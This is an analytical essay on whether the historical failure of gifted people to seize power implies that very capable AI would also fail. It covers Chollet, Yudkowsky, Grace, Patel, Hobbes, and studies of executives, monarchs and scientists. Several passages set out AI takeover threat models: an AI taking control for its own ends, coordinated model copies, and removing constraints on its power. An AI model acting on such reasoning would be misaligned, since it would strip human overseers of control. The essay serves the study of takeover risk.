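# Why exceptionally capable people have never taken over the world, and whether AI differs

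## The question and the argument from history

John von Neumann (1903–1957) was a Hungarian-born American mathematician who worked on quantum theory, founded game theory and designed early electronic computers. In his last years he was one of the most sought-after advisers in Washington. *Passing of a Great Mind*, his obituary in *Life* magazine (Blair, 1957), describes a day when the Secretary of Defense, the Secretary of the Air Force and most of the Air Force's senior officers gathered in his hospital suite to consult him while they still could. The physicist Hans Bethe, who had worked with him on the wartime atomic bomb project, had sometimes wondered whether a brain like von Neumann's indicated a species superior to man.

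Yet von Neumann advised governments but never ruled one. His highest office was a seat on the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear programme. President Eisenhower picked him to fill a vacancy there, as Physics Today's *Atomic Energy Commission* (1954) reported. His advice was very influential on some matters but not on others. When the American intercontinental missile project bogged down in 1954, study groups under his direction worked through the problems of guidance and heat resistance, and Eisenhower later gave the project the highest priority. But no president acted on his calls for a preventive war. According to Blair, he urged the United States after 1945 to build stronger atomic weapons and use them before the Soviet Union had any, and in 1950 he was still asking why the bombing should wait until tomorrow.

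Whether scientists could even get a hearing depended on who was in office. Physics Today's *Eisenhower, scientists, and Sputnik* quotes the physicist I. I. Rabi, who recalled that Soviet scientists could approach Stalin directly while no American scientist had access to Roosevelt or Truman.

No scientist, conqueror or fraudster, however gifted, has ever gained lasting control of the world, and von Neumann was no exception. Some writers infer that a very intelligent AI would not gain it either. Others think this doesn't follow, because an AI would be free of many of the limits that held those people back.

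Judging the inference requires defining four terms. A takeover occurs when a person, a group or an AI gains control over the world's main decisions in a way that others can no longer reverse. Ability is skill at reasoning, planning, learning and dealing with others, apart from any office or money a person holds. Power is the capacity to bring about outcomes that others oppose, including through people who obey. Leverage is how much power or effect a given advantage in ability yields. For example, von Neumann had high leverage where a calculation could settle the matter and the people in charge already wanted the answer, but very little where they had to agree to something they did not want.

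### The argument in steps

Put as a series of steps, the argument from history is short:

1. People differ greatly in ability.
2. The ablest people have not gained power in proportion to their ability, and none of them has carried out a takeover.
3. So ability beyond the human range would not bring a takeover either.

Besides the first two steps, the conclusion requires the assumption that whatever stopped people from turning ability into power would also stop an AI that is far more capable than people and built differently. Most of the dispute is about that assumption, though some critics also question the first two steps.

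François Chollet, who created the Keras software library for machine learning, stated the argument sharply in a 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. An intelligence explosion is a supposed process in which an AI slightly above human level designs a better AI, which designs a better one still, until human intelligence is far behind. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI, published a rebuttal, *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), that quotes the essay passage by passage.

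Chollet argued that how well people solve problems depends mainly on their surroundings, in which he included the body, upbringing, tools, other people and accumulated culture. If the brain were the main factor, he reasoned, the rare people with IQs far outside the normal range would also live lives far outside it. They would solve problems that everyone thought unsolvable and take over the world, which they do not do. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago would have spoken one language of fewer than 5,000 words, never learned to read, and had little chance to use their abilities. Chollet thought that people today are still limited by their environment rather than their brains. He concluded that an AI with a superhuman brain, placed in a human body in the modern world, would probably achieve no more than a smart contemporary human.

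That last thought experiment assumes much of its conclusion. Putting the AI into one human body limits it to one pair of hands, one place and one stream of experience, and those limits may be what held gifted people back. Chollet's point about surroundings still holds, since an AI also has to act through machines, institutions and people that it did not make. But the argument then depends on which surroundings an AI has, and we cannot learn that from the lives of people with high IQs.

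The second step also has a weak spot. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson answered the claim that exceptional people do not solve exceptional problems by naming von Neumann, Newton and Einstein. Another computer scientist, Boaz Barak, agreed with Chollet that the individuals who changed the course of history seldom did it by intelligence alone, and cited the unhappy life of the prodigy William James Sidis as an example of exceptional intelligence that did not lead to such influence. But Barak disagreed with Chollet about the pace of science. Chollet thought progress was roughly linear, while Barak thought it was accelerating because each advance supplies tools for the next. Barak also held that scientific discovery would speed up if someone could simulate a population of average people in greater numbers and at a faster speed. One can accept everything Chollet wrote about gifted individuals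 and still expect a great deal from such a population.

Towell, in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, quotes a more recent post in which Chollet gives a different reason for doubt. Chollet calls intelligence a conversion ratio with an upper bound, and compares raising it to making a ball rounder, where further polishing eventually makes little difference. Towell agrees that intelligence is not a single quantity like height, but thinks the post is mostly wrong. If Chollet is right, the returns to ability shrink at the top whatever the surroundings. The historical cases give little help here, because nobody knows how close humans already are to the upper bound.

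A 2026 version of the argument starts from the people who hold power. *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (Patel, 2026), an essay of 16 May by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, recounts a conversation in which Patel defined intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains. The other person replied that Donald Trump must then be the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel conceded the point and added that, by that definition, Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. Defining intelligence as skill with abstract concepts avoids this conclusion, but then the most powerful people are plainly not the most intelligent, since "the physicists are not running the world." Patel suspects that extreme power correlates even less with this kind of skill than with height, but the essay offers no figures.

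On Patel's account, people are powerful because they have the authority and trust to get many others to work with them. Games like Go and Diplomacy mislead our intuitions because their designers isolated strategic reasoning and made it decide the outcome. Trump's power comes from a government that hundreds of millions of people regard as legitimate, not from his intelligence alone. *Intelligence as Privilege Escalation* reaches a similar view using a concept from computer security, "privilege escalation", which means gaining access rights that nobody granted. It doubts that any individual in history has gained as much access as quickly as people fear an AI might, and suggests that doing so may get harder as more of the world's assets sit behind keys that particular people hold. It nonetheless holds that a more intelligent digital "species" might upset the whole arrangement, much as humans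 upset the one that chimpanzees lived under.

Patel is right that if intelligence just means getting one's way, "a superintelligent AI would be powerful" is true by definition and uninformative about AI. Separating ability from position removes the problem. It also shows the limits of using physicists as a test, because ability includes dealing with other people, and neither an IQ test nor a career in physics measures much of that. Stalin rose inside a party and a state that others had founded, but he also outmanoeuvred the rest of its leadership. The essay accepts that a digital mind could have whatever skills and drives Trump has. Patel's claim about AI is narrower. He argues that companies are now making models better at economically valuable tasks such as coding, and that getting better at those tasks is not strongly tied to gaining power.

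The essay's discussion of groups gives some support to the case for AI takeover. Patel cites the economist Garett Jones, who found that IQ is only modestly correlated with income among individuals, while a nation's average IQ is strongly correlated with how the nation fares. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine and died poor, but Britain, which had many people like him, built a global empire. Patel therefore expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else through ordinary commerce, and does not expect a single AI to outthink the world. A reader who replied on the Effective Altruism Forum asked what happens when one very capable AI runs as thousands of near-identical copies with common goals. Those copies would resemble Britain more than Trevithick, so although Patel's distinction between individuals and groups is sound, an AI may belong with the groups.

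### Hobbes on natural equality

Hobbes had already asked in *Leviathan* (1651) why no one person masters all the rest. In chapter 13 he claimed that nature has made people roughly equal. One man may be stronger or quicker than another, but "the weakest has strength enough to kill the strongest", either by secret scheming or by joining with others who are in the same danger. Hobbes thought people were even more equal in mental ability, except in science, which few people have, and only in a few things. He argued that prudence comes from experience, which people gain equally if they apply themselves to the same things for the same time. As evidence, he noted that nearly everyone is content with his own share of wisdom.

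Hobbes and Chollet explain the same fact in nearly opposite ways. Chollet thinks people differ greatly in ability but that these differences have little effect on their power. Hobbes thought the differences themselves were small, so that nobody is far enough above the others to be safe from them. Which of them is right hardly matters when only people are involved, but it matters a great deal for AI. If ability adds little power at any level, a far abler machine would gain little from being abler. If people are merely too alike for any of them to dominate, their history doesn't show what a machine outside the human range could do, which is roughly how Eliezer Yudkowsky answered Chollet for MIRI.

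The equality Hobbes describes in chapter 13 also depends on facts about human bodies and human time that intelligence itself does not require. Even the strongest man has a single body that an enemy can kill, and he gathers experience no faster than his neighbours. He also has to sleep, and Hobbes notes that people lock their doors when they do.

Chapter 10 of the book defines a man's power as his present means to obtain some future good. The greatest human power is that of many people united by consent in one person. Having servants or friends is also power, "for they are strengths united". David Hume later made the related point that every ruler depends on opinion. Chapter 10 describes the sciences, by contrast, as "small Power", because only someone who has learned a science can recognise it in another. Fortifications and engines of war do count as power, and they come from mathematics,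 but ordinary people credit the craftsman who makes them. This fits von Neumann well, because his mathematics went into weapons, but other men owned them and decided how to use them.

In chapter 17 Hobbes argued that even a great multitude cannot protect its members if each follows his own judgement, because they hinder one another and "a very few that agree together" can subdue them. He thought bees and ants can live together without a ruler because their private good is the same as the common good. People agree by covenant, which is artificial, so they need a common power to hold them to it. Anyone trying to take over the world would therefore have trouble keeping followers together. The passage also implies that a small group whose members really agree can defeat a far larger one whose members do not. Hobbes had no reason to consider whether many copies of one AI would behave like the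 ants or like the people.

### What an AI is, and whose takeover it would be

A model is a trained AI system. It is stored as a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who has the file can duplicate the model exactly. A copy is one running instance of a model. Each copy has its own task and recent history, so two copies can do unrelated work at the same time. A copy is called an agent when someone gives it a goal and lets it act over many steps with tools such as a browser or a command line. Inference compute is the computing power used to run models rather than train them, and it determines how many copies can run at once and how fast.

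In late 2026, the strongest models work as agents, alone or in large teams, and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. None has gained control of the world's main decisions, and methods for aligning models with human intentions and monitoring them are still imperfect.

Chollet reasoned that if brainpower were what mattered, exceptional minds would solve major outstanding problems and also gain exceptional control over their environment. AI models have now solved a good number of such problems but gained little such control. This fits Patel's distinction between scientific skill and power, but the evidence is still early because people decide where these models run and what they can access.

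Discussions of AI takeover often treat two different events as one. In one, an AI takes control for ends of its own. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in an interview with Patel, gave the basic reason to fear this, which is that the world will often be more the way you want it if you control everything than if you remain an instrument of someone else's will. Carlsmith added that the calculation gets much more complicated when power is spread out and developers have had some success shaping the AI's values. The AI then has to weigh what it would gain, how likely the attempt is to succeed, and how good its alternative is.

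In the other scenario, a person uses AI to take control. Explaining why a politician or the head of a company might want that requires no theory of machine motives. Such a person may also already have a position of authority, money and lawful access to the machines, all of which an AI acting for itself would have to obtain. The AI adds labour that might otherwise have to come from people who could refuse. However, the person is still mortal and has to make sure that the AI obeys.

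The limits that have held people back bear on these two cases differently, and they are of several kinds:

- Returns to ability may be weak, so that even a large gain in skill buys only a little power. This would hold for a machine as much as for a mathematician.
- A person has one working life and sleeps through part of it. Whoever runs a model can run many copies day and night, as far as the inference compute allows.
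- Plots need secrecy, and every human accomplice is someone who might talk. An AI might need fewer accomplices, but it runs on computers whose owners can record what it does.
- Rulers depend on helpers: soldiers, officials, engineers, people who keep the power stations going. How far machines can replace them matters most to a person who wants to rule without anyone's consent.
- Coordination costs time and effort, and they grow with the size of a project. Copies of one model share their weights, which may or may not mean that they share a purpose.
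- Rivals join forces against anyone who pulls ahead. An AI would face other AIs as well as governments and armies.
- Death ends any personal rule that defeat or overthrow has not ended already. A file of weights does not age, though anyone who controls all the computers that hold it can delete it.

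## How far ability leads to high office and wealth

Patel suspected that extreme power correlates even less with skill at abstract thought than with height, but gave no figures. Swedish military records provide some. Between 1970 and 1996, the army examined nearly all Swedish men at about age 18. It measured their height and gave them written tests of reasoning, vocabulary, spatial sense and technical understanding. Psychologists then interviewed them and rated their emotional stability, persistence and willingness to take responsibility. Because most of the men did not yet have careers, economists can compare their scores with what they later became without worrying that success had raised the scores.

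These studies report differences in standard deviations (SD), a measure of spread. In a normal distribution (a bell curve), about one person in six is more than 1 SD above the average, and about one in 44 is more than 2 SD above it. On most IQ tests, 1 SD is 15 points.

### Who reaches the top

Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, in *Are CEOs born leaders?* (2018), followed 1.3 million Swedish men, about 26,000 of whom ran a company at some point between 2004 and 2010. The median head of a large company, defined as one with assets above 10 billion kronor (about $1.3 billion), had scored higher than 83% of men on the cognitive tests and higher than 92% in the interview, and was taller than 74%. Cognitive ability therefore predicted success in business better than height did, contrary to what Patel's guess would suggest, but the interview rating predicted it better than either. When companies selected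 chief executives, a centimetre of height counted for about as much as 0.9 IQ points.

The economists combined the three traits into one score, weighting each by how well it predicted becoming a chief executive. The median head of a large company ranked in the top 5% of men. But 5% of 1.3 million is more than 60,000 people, and almost none of them ever ran a large company. Some preferred medicine or research, but about 18,000 were working as managers, and for every large-company chief executive, more than 100 men who scored this high held lesser management jobs. Adams and colleagues doubt that so many of them turned down the top job by choice, and conclude that the traits look necessary for reaching it but not sufficient. "Necessary" may be a little strong, because founders who still ran their own firms scored lower on average than the executives whom non-family firms appointed.

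These men stood out more in pay than in their traits. The median head of a large company earned more than 99.9% of the population. Heads of large companies earned about 12 times as much as people outside the elite professions, and still 9.7 times as much after the economists adjusted for the three traits. Among chief executives, the traits accounted for about 7% of the variation in firm size and 9% of the variation in pay.

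The pattern is similar in Swedish politics. *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) matched the army's scores to the records of everyone who stood for parliament or a municipal council between 1982 and 2010. Average ability rose with rank, from losing candidates to elected councillors to mayors to members of parliament. Mayors scored 0.68 SD above the average man on the cognitive tests and 0.70 SD above him on the leadership rating. Members of parliament scored 0.84 SD above him on the cognitive tests.

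Family privilege explains only a small part of this. Elected politicians' lead over their own brothers on the cognitive tests was 70% as large as their lead over the population, and councillors' fathers had almost exactly the same distribution of incomes as other people's fathers. So Swedish parties seem to pick people for their ability, but not from the far end of the range, since about one man in five scores at least 0.84 SD above average. Among the professions Dal Bó and colleagues compared, doctors had the highest cognitive scores, followed by academic economists and political scientists, whose leadership scores were among the lowest.

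The evidence on wealth is in dispute. *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) studied 59,000 Swedish men and found that average ability rose with wages up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at about one standard deviation above the mean. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them. Linköping University's summary of the study (2023) added that ability was also unrelated to differences in prestige among accountants, doctors, lawyers, professors, judges and members of parliament. The University of Amsterdam (2023) quoted the suggestion that luck and social background probably play a large part, and cautioned that the findings cover only cognitive skills among men in Sweden.

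A later paper, *Notes on the shape of the ability earnings relation*, reports the opposite, that the relationship gets steeper near the top, both in men's average earnings at each level of ability and in their average ability at each level of earnings. The conflict may come from measuring income at different career stages. In *IQ & Income*, the blogger persistentruminator found that ten years into men's working lives, average ability was roughly flat across the top 4 percentiles of income. Twenty years in, ability was still rising with income, although more slowly above the 90th percentile.

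The plateau is therefore doubtful. The chief executives are further evidence against it, since their pay rose with cognitive ability in nearly a straight line, even among the top few per cent of scorers. But the case for weak returns to ability doesn't depend on a plateau, because the men who run Sweden's largest companies and those who sit in its parliament average only about 1 SD above everyone else in cognitive ability, and a great many equally able people do neither.

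### What ability does for people already in power

Ability might matter much more for using a powerful post well than for getting one. Modern leaders are a poor test of this, because the ability that helps them govern also helped them get the job. Hereditary monarchs are a better test, because they ruled by birth, whatever their talents.

In *History's Masters*, Ottinger and Voigtländer (2025) studied 339 monarchs who ruled 13 European states between about 1000 and 1800. They took their ratings of ability from Frederick Adams Woods, an American biologist who in the early twentieth century used reference works and national histories to grade rulers as capable, incapable or in between. Woods also graded how well each state fared during the reign in areas such as finances, trade, law and order, and diplomatic standing. The economists added two measures that do not rest on anyone's judgement,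 the change in the state's territory and the change in its urban population during the reign.

Among reigns within the same state, state performance was on average 0.62 SD better and territorial growth about 11% greater under a ruler who was 1 SD more able. This simple comparison could be misleading, because a historian who knows that a reign went well may rate the king as clever for that reason, and a prosperous court may educate its heirs better. The economists needed something that changed a ruler's ability but had no other connection with the fortunes of his state, so they used inbreeding.

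Europe's royal families had intermarried for centuries, and nobody knew that this harmed the children. The coefficient of inbreeding is the percentage chance that a person's two copies of a gene are identical because both came from the same ancestor. It is 6.25 for the child of first cousins and 25 for the child of a brother and sister. The parents of Carlos II of Spain were uncle and niece, but their ancestors had intermarried so often that his coefficient was 25.36. He began to talk at four and to walk at eight, and Spain declined under him. Some sixty years later, Carlos III, whose coefficient was 3.9, presided over a recovery.

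The calculation has two steps. Across the 238 reigns with good genealogical records, 1 SD more inbreeding lowered a ruler's ability by 0.314 SD. It also lowered the performance of the state by 0.253 SD. If inbreeding hurt the state only by making the ruler less able, then dividing one figure by the other gives the effect of ability itself:

0.253 / 0.314 ≈ 0.8

By this estimate, a ruler 1 SD more able improved the state's performance by 0.8 SD. The same calculation gives 16% more territory and 14% more people in towns. More able rulers took part in fewer foreign wars and won a larger share of their battles, which suggests that they chose their wars carefully.

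The method could mislead if weak states were more likely to marry their heirs to cousins, since inbreeding would then be a symptom of decline. To test this, Ottinger and Voigtländer repeated the analysis using only inbreeding from marriages before the parents' generation, which the parents could hardly have calculated, and the results held. Inbreeding also affected rulers' temperament, such as their emotional stability. In an exploratory analysis, cognitive ability accounted for about three-quarters of the effect on the state, so the figure of 0.8 may somewhat overstate the effect of ability.

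Relying on one historian's grades is another weakness. However, the economists got similar results when they regraded the rulers themselves. Woods also believed that royal intermarriage produced better kings, so his bias should have hidden the effect rather than created it.

The study has a more serious limit as evidence of what exceptional ability can do, because the harm came almost entirely from the most inbred 30% of rulers. It is therefore best at showing how much damage an impaired king could do. Woods used only three grades, so a brilliant king and a merely competent one could both get the top grade, and we can learn little from the results about the difference between them.

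The benefits of ability also depended on how free the ruler was to act. Ottinger and Voigtländer scored the legal and practical limits on each monarch, based on the years before the reign began. For rulers who faced few limits, one standard deviation more ability led to about 14% more territory and 16% more people in towns. For rulers who faced substantial limits, usually from a parliament, the estimated effect was slightly negative but statistically indistinguishable from zero. Within England, the ability of monarchs mattered about as much before 1600 as it did in France or Spain, but the relationship disappeared afterwards.

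This second result is less certain than the first. The economists acknowledge that inbreeding does not predict ability among constrained rulers well enough to give a precise estimate, and in the simple comparison without inbreeding, towns tended to grow under able rulers whether or not a parliament constrained them. But the finding fits the territorial data and the English case, and it makes sense. A king's good judgement changed borders because soldiers and officials carried out his orders. Where a parliament could refuse, the same judgement had less effect. Limits on what an AI may do could reduce the effect of its ability in the same way, so long as the AI cannot remove them. Kings sometimes could remove theirs, as Charles I did when he dissolved the English parliament in 1629 and ruled without one.

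### Leaders, deaths and luck

Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken (2005) studied national leaders since the Second World War who died in office of natural causes or in accidents. The timing of such deaths is unrelated to the state of the economy, so if growth shifts afterwards, the change of leader is a plausible cause. Growth did shift, most strongly where the dead leader was an autocrat. Ottinger and Voigtländer, who describe this work, put the change under autocrats at 2.1 percentage points of growth a year. They also point out that Jones and Olken could not observe how able the leaders were, and that the choice of successor, unlike the death, was not random. Besley and colleagues later came closer to measuring the effect of ability when they found that growth fell especially sharply after a well-educated leader was lost by chance.

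Luck can also make leaders look more different than they are. A four-year term may happen to coincide with a boom or a slump, so average growth would differ between terms even if every leader had the same effect. In *Leadership or Luck?* (2021), Christopher Berry and Anthony Fowler proposed shuffling the leaders among the terms many times by computer and testing whether the real arrangement explains more of the variation than the shuffled ones do. Ottinger and Voigtländer ran a similar check on the monarchs. They randomly reassigned each state's inbreeding scores among its rulers many times, and very few of the reassignments produced an effect as large as the one found with the real scores.

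The evidence from business looks very different. Adams and colleagues followed Swedish chief executives who moved between firms and found that individual executives affected how their firms behaved. Yet the three traits from the army tests explained only 1.5% to 3.1% of the differences in these effects. Firms under executives with higher cognitive scores had slightly lower operating returns, perhaps because struggling firms seek cleverer managers.

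The way they got the job probably explains part of why ability matters so much for kings and so little for chief executives. Kings inherited their thrones, so they ranged from people who could barely function to people of real talent. Companies had already turned away nearly everyone of low ability before the economists began to measure. If people are much alike in a trait, it cannot explain much of the difference between them, however important it is. Height, for instance, may be a poor guide to which professional basketball player scores most, because nearly all of them are tall. The same point matters a great deal for the argument about AI.

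### What a modest correlation implies

A correlation measures how closely two quantities go together, on a scale from −1 to 1. If ability and power have a correlation of 0.3, people 1 standard deviation above the mean in ability will, on average, be 0.3 standard deviations above the mean in power. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variation the two have in common, which here is 9%. Traits also explain 9% of the variation in Swedish chief executives' pay. Nobody has measured the correlation between ability and power worldwide, but 0.3 is a reasonable figure to try.

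About 1 person in 3.5 million is at least 5 SD above average in ability. If ability and power are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.3, someone at 5 SD has an expected power of 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 SD above average, with a spread of √(1 − 0.3²), or about 0.95 SD, around that value. The most powerful millionth of humanity is at least 4.75 SD above average in power. That threshold is (4.75 − 1.5) / 0.95, or about 3.4, spreads above the expected value, so this person has about a 1 in 3,000 chance of reaching it. The table repeats the calculation for higher correlations. Its last column assumes a world population of 8.2 billion, which would include about 2,350 people of this ability.

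| Correlation of ability with power | Expected power of a person at +5 SD in ability | Chance of being in the top millionth for power | How many of the 2,350 would be there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | +1.5 SD | about 1 in 3,000 | fewer than 1 |
| 0.5 | +2.5 SD | about 1 in 200 | about 11 |
| 0.8 | +4.0 SD | about 1 in 10 | about 245 |

At a correlation of 0.3, we should expect the most able people alive to be missing from the list of the most powerful. Ability still improves their chances. A person of average ability has about 1 chance in 3 million of making the list, and an exceptional person's chance is roughly a thousand times better. That chance is still tiny because there are so few such people and so many other routes to power. Nobody disputed that the correlation is well below 1, and we can't conclude more than that from the fact that von Neumann never ruled anything.

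For several reasons, we can learn very little about AI from this calculation. It would predict that a machine 20 SD above the human average in ability would have power 6 SD above the average, more than all but a handful of people now hold.

The data stop far below von Neumann's level of ability. On the Swedish army's nine-point scale, everyone more than 1.75 SD above average, or about 4% of men, gets the top score, so von Neumann and a good Stockholm engineer would both have scored 9. Adams and colleagues could divide the top group further, but only into slices of about 1% of the population. Even the example of a person at 5 SD is well beyond anything they measured.

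There is also no agreed meaning for a machine being 20 standard deviations (SD) above the human average in ability. An SD of ability describes how people differ from one another, and test designers set it by ranking people. In a population of 8 billion, a normal curve puts the highest person at a little over 6 SD.

A correlation also depends on how much each quantity varies in the group being studied. Suppose that power equals a fixed return on each unit of ability plus the effect of everything else, such as family, money, timing and luck. If the effect of everything else varies about three times as much as the effect of ability, the correlation between ability and power is about 0.3. If people varied ten times as much in ability and the return on each unit stayed the same, the correlation would be above 0.9. So a correlation can be low even when the return on ability is high. It can also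 be low because the return is low, and we can't distinguish the two cases from the correlation alone.

Finally, everyone has one body and has to sleep, so no study of people can show how much a person would gain from having a thousand bodies or never sleeping.

### Whether human differences set a bound

Katja Grace, who founded the research project AI Impacts, thinks the evidence from people still has some bearing on AI. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) lists gaps in the usual argument that AI endangers humanity's survival. One is the assumption that greater intelligence eventually outweighs every other advantage. Money, allies, social standing and a reputation for honesty also help people gain power, and an AI might have little of these. Grace observes that people with an IQ of 130 seem to earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ.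 Elected politicians are somewhat cleverer than their voters, and Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, is not a major force in the world.

Grace also distinguishes two claims that are easily confused. The first is that whoever has more control today will tend to have even more tomorrow. The second is that whoever is more intelligent today will have more control tomorrow, even against someone who starts with more of everything else. Arguments for expecting an AI takeover often need the second claim, which Grace knows of no good reason to believe.

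Able kings gained ground in reign after reign, so intelligence can turn into more control over time. But each of them began with a throne, an army and a treasury. This evidence fits better with the idea that ability multiplies the resources a person already has than with the idea that it makes up for having none. If so, it matters a good deal whether an AI starts with nothing or companies and governments have already put it in charge of important work.

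In his reply to Chollet for MIRI, Yudkowsky argues that people are too alike for their differences to settle anything. He compares humans to cars of the same make and model, with slightly different engine sizes and ornaments. Einstein's brain was not a hundred times larger than other people's or ten thousand times faster, and his genes could not have given him much mental machinery that others lacked. Suppose a new mental ability needed ten genes working together, each carried by half the population. Only about 1 person in 1,000 would inherit all ten (½¹⁰ = 1/1,024), too few for natural selection to favour the full set much. Complex machinery therefore has to be nearly universal in a species before evolution can build on it, so people differ mostly in small ways.

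He adds that an observation favours one theory over another only if it is more likely under that theory than under the other. The von Neumann we know could have existed in a world where a mind far beyond his could do extraordinary things, and also in a world where it could not. If so, we cannot learn from his life which world we live in.

Grace thinks the claim that people are nearly identical is false. In chess, the best and worst human players are about 2,000 points apart on the Elo scale, on which a 400-point lead means the stronger player should score about ten times as much as the weaker. By the rough estimates Grace cites, an amateur is between 400 and 2,800 points better than someone who moves at random, so the human range may be as wide as the gap between random play and amateur play. Computers also took decades to cross the human range, reaching amateur level in the 1950s and beating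 the world champion only in 1997.

Brains built to the same plan can perform very differently after years of practice, so Yudkowsky can be right that human brains are alike while Grace is right that human performance varies widely. The chess evidence also covers only the human range and what lies below it, but an AI's prospects depend on how far ability can rise above that range. Yudkowsky's example of ability above it is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself and surpassed all human players in three days. The best human play was clearly well below the limit in Go. But a program can play millions of games of Go against itself and learn at once who won each one, and nobody can practise taking over a government that way.

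Yudkowsky's reply answers Chollet by showing that the human range sets no upper bound on what a more capable mind could achieve. It does not show that such a mind would gain power, and he says he is not trying to make that whole case. The human data are still useful, because if even small gains in ability brought overwhelming power whatever else a person had, we should see it within the human range, and we don't. The data rule out the steepest returns to ability but leave open what happens above the human range.

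MIRI's reply uses chimpanzees as evidence from outside the human range. They share about 95% of our genetic material, but even the cleverest chimpanzee has never built a rocket. Someone who studied only chimpanzees might conclude that differences in intelligence have little effect on the world, and would be badly wrong about humans. Yudkowsky asks anyone who thinks superhuman intelligence would bring little extra power to explain why the same argument does not apply to humans and chimpanzees.

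No single human built a rocket. A person alone in a forest, with no tools and nobody to learn from, does not obviously have much more control over it than a chimpanzee does. The large difference is between human societies, which pass on what they learn, and chimpanzee groups, which pass on very little. Grace suggests that some of the small changes separating our brains from those of other primates may have helped us communicate. If so, comparing humans with chimpanzees shows what happened when a species began to accumulate knowledge, and we cannot infer from it what a single cleverer individual could do.

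Intelligence also did not bring humans control of the planet quickly, which weakens the comparison. People with brains much like ours lived for well over a hundred thousand years before any of them farmed. Other species give the comparison little support either. Grace points out that elephants are far more intelligent than gnats but do not rule them. Humans are the only clear case of intelligence leading to dominance among animals, and that took a whole species and a shared culture.

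Still, culture cannot fully replace individual ability. A chimpanzee raised in a human home is surrounded by books and tools but never becomes an engineer, because its brain cannot make use of them. Humans needed a certain level of individual ability before culture could accumulate, and after that most of the growth in what they could do came from culture. The comparison with chimpanzees therefore supports a narrower claim than people usually draw from it, namely that a difference in ability can matter enormously when it opens up a resource that lesser minds cannot use at all.

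It is not clear what the next such resource would be for an AI. An AI can read most of what people have written down, and Grace guesses that AI systems will be better than people at drawing on it. But people can use that knowledge too, so it would not set an AI apart the way culture set humans apart from chimpanzees. And much of what lets a person act on knowledge, such as a job, legal rights and the trust of colleagues, comes from other people, who may decide not to give it to a machine.

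## What one great scientist adds

Kings and chief executives work through other people, so their careers say little about what ability achieves by itself. Science looks like a fairer test, since a proof needs nobody's consent to be correct, and scientists differ enormously in how much they produce. In 1926 Alfred Lotka, a statistician at an American insurance company, counted the publications of about 6,900 chemists and 1,300 physicists. He found that the number of authors falls roughly with the square of the number of papers:

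a_n = a_1 / n²

Here a_1 is the number of authors with one paper and a_n is the number with n papers. Under this formula, called Lotka's law, a quarter as many people publish two papers as publish one, and a hundredth as many publish ten. The table applies the law to 10,000 authors.

| Papers (n) | Authors with exactly n | Authors with n or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,079 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 1,520 | 3,921 |
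| 5 | 243 | 1,345 |
| 10 | 61 | 639 |
| 100 | fewer than 1 | 61 |

If nobody writes more than 100 papers, the 6% of authors with ten or more papers produce about 45% of the total. In 1957 the physicist William Shockley suggested how such gaps could arise among people who are not very different. Publishing a paper takes several skills, such as choosing a good problem, recognising a result and writing it up, and Shockley thought their effects multiply. Someone 50% better than a colleague at each of eight skills would then publish about 25 times as much (1.5⁸ ≈ 25.6). If so, small advantages matter far more in research than the Swedish data suggest they do in business. But part of the gap comes from position, because prolific scientists also attract more money and assistants, and put their names on the papers that result.

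We also can't learn from paper counts what would have happened without the person who wrote the papers. Economists have tried to estimate this by studying scientists who died early.

### When a star scientist dies

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008), in *Superstar Extinction*, studied 112 eminent life scientists who died suddenly while still active in research, at an average age of 57. They matched the scientists' 5,267 co-authors with similar researchers whose own eminent co-authors had lived. The co-authors' output, with each paper weighted by how often its journal is cited, fell by 5 to 8% after the death and did not recover.

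The fall took three or four years to become clear, perhaps because the co-authors were still using the dead scientist's last ideas. Lost contacts do not seem to explain it, since the fall was no larger for co-authors of stars with connections to grant panels. It was larger for co-authors who worked on the topics most similar to the star's, and for co-authors of the most cited stars. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that the co-authors had lost a source of ideas they could not replace.

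A 5 to 8% fall in output is small for one researcher, but the average star in the data had 47 co-authors. Together, the co-authors lost about as much output as two to four of them would normally produce, in addition to the papers the star would have written.

Most people in a field never worked with its star, though, and their output can rise after the star dies. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin examined the deaths of 452 eminent life scientists in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019). They used the keywords and wording of papers to identify 3,076 narrow subfields around the scientists' recent work, and compared these with about 31,000 subfields whose stars had lived. After a death, the star's former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield, while everyone else published 8.6% more. Collaborators had written only about 11% of the papers before the death,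 so the increase made up the whole loss within five years.

The extra papers came mostly from outsiders who had done little or no work in the subfield before. They drew on newer science, seldom built on the star's work, and were disproportionately likely to be highly cited. The stars had rarely controlled money or journals. In their last five years, only three of the 452 sat on a grant panel and three edited a journal. But outsiders entered mainly where the star had been especially eminent, so the prospect of challenging a famous name may have been enough to keep them away.

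A great scientist gives colleagues ideas they would not have had, but also discourages work that others would have done. The scientist's net effect on a field is much smaller than their publication list suggests. The economists warn against applying this finding to fields organised differently, such as pure mathematics, where teams are very small. Paper counts would also fail to show the value of a single idea that nobody else would have had.

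### Multiple discoveries and the burden of knowledge

The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1961 that few scientific discoveries depend on any one person. Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus, Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection, and Merton thought this was the normal pattern in science. He and Elinor Barber examined 264 discoveries that two or more people had made independently. Most had two discoverers, and two had nine. In Merton's view, once a field has the right tools and its researchers have noticed the right problem, someone will find the answer, and losing any one scientist only delays it.

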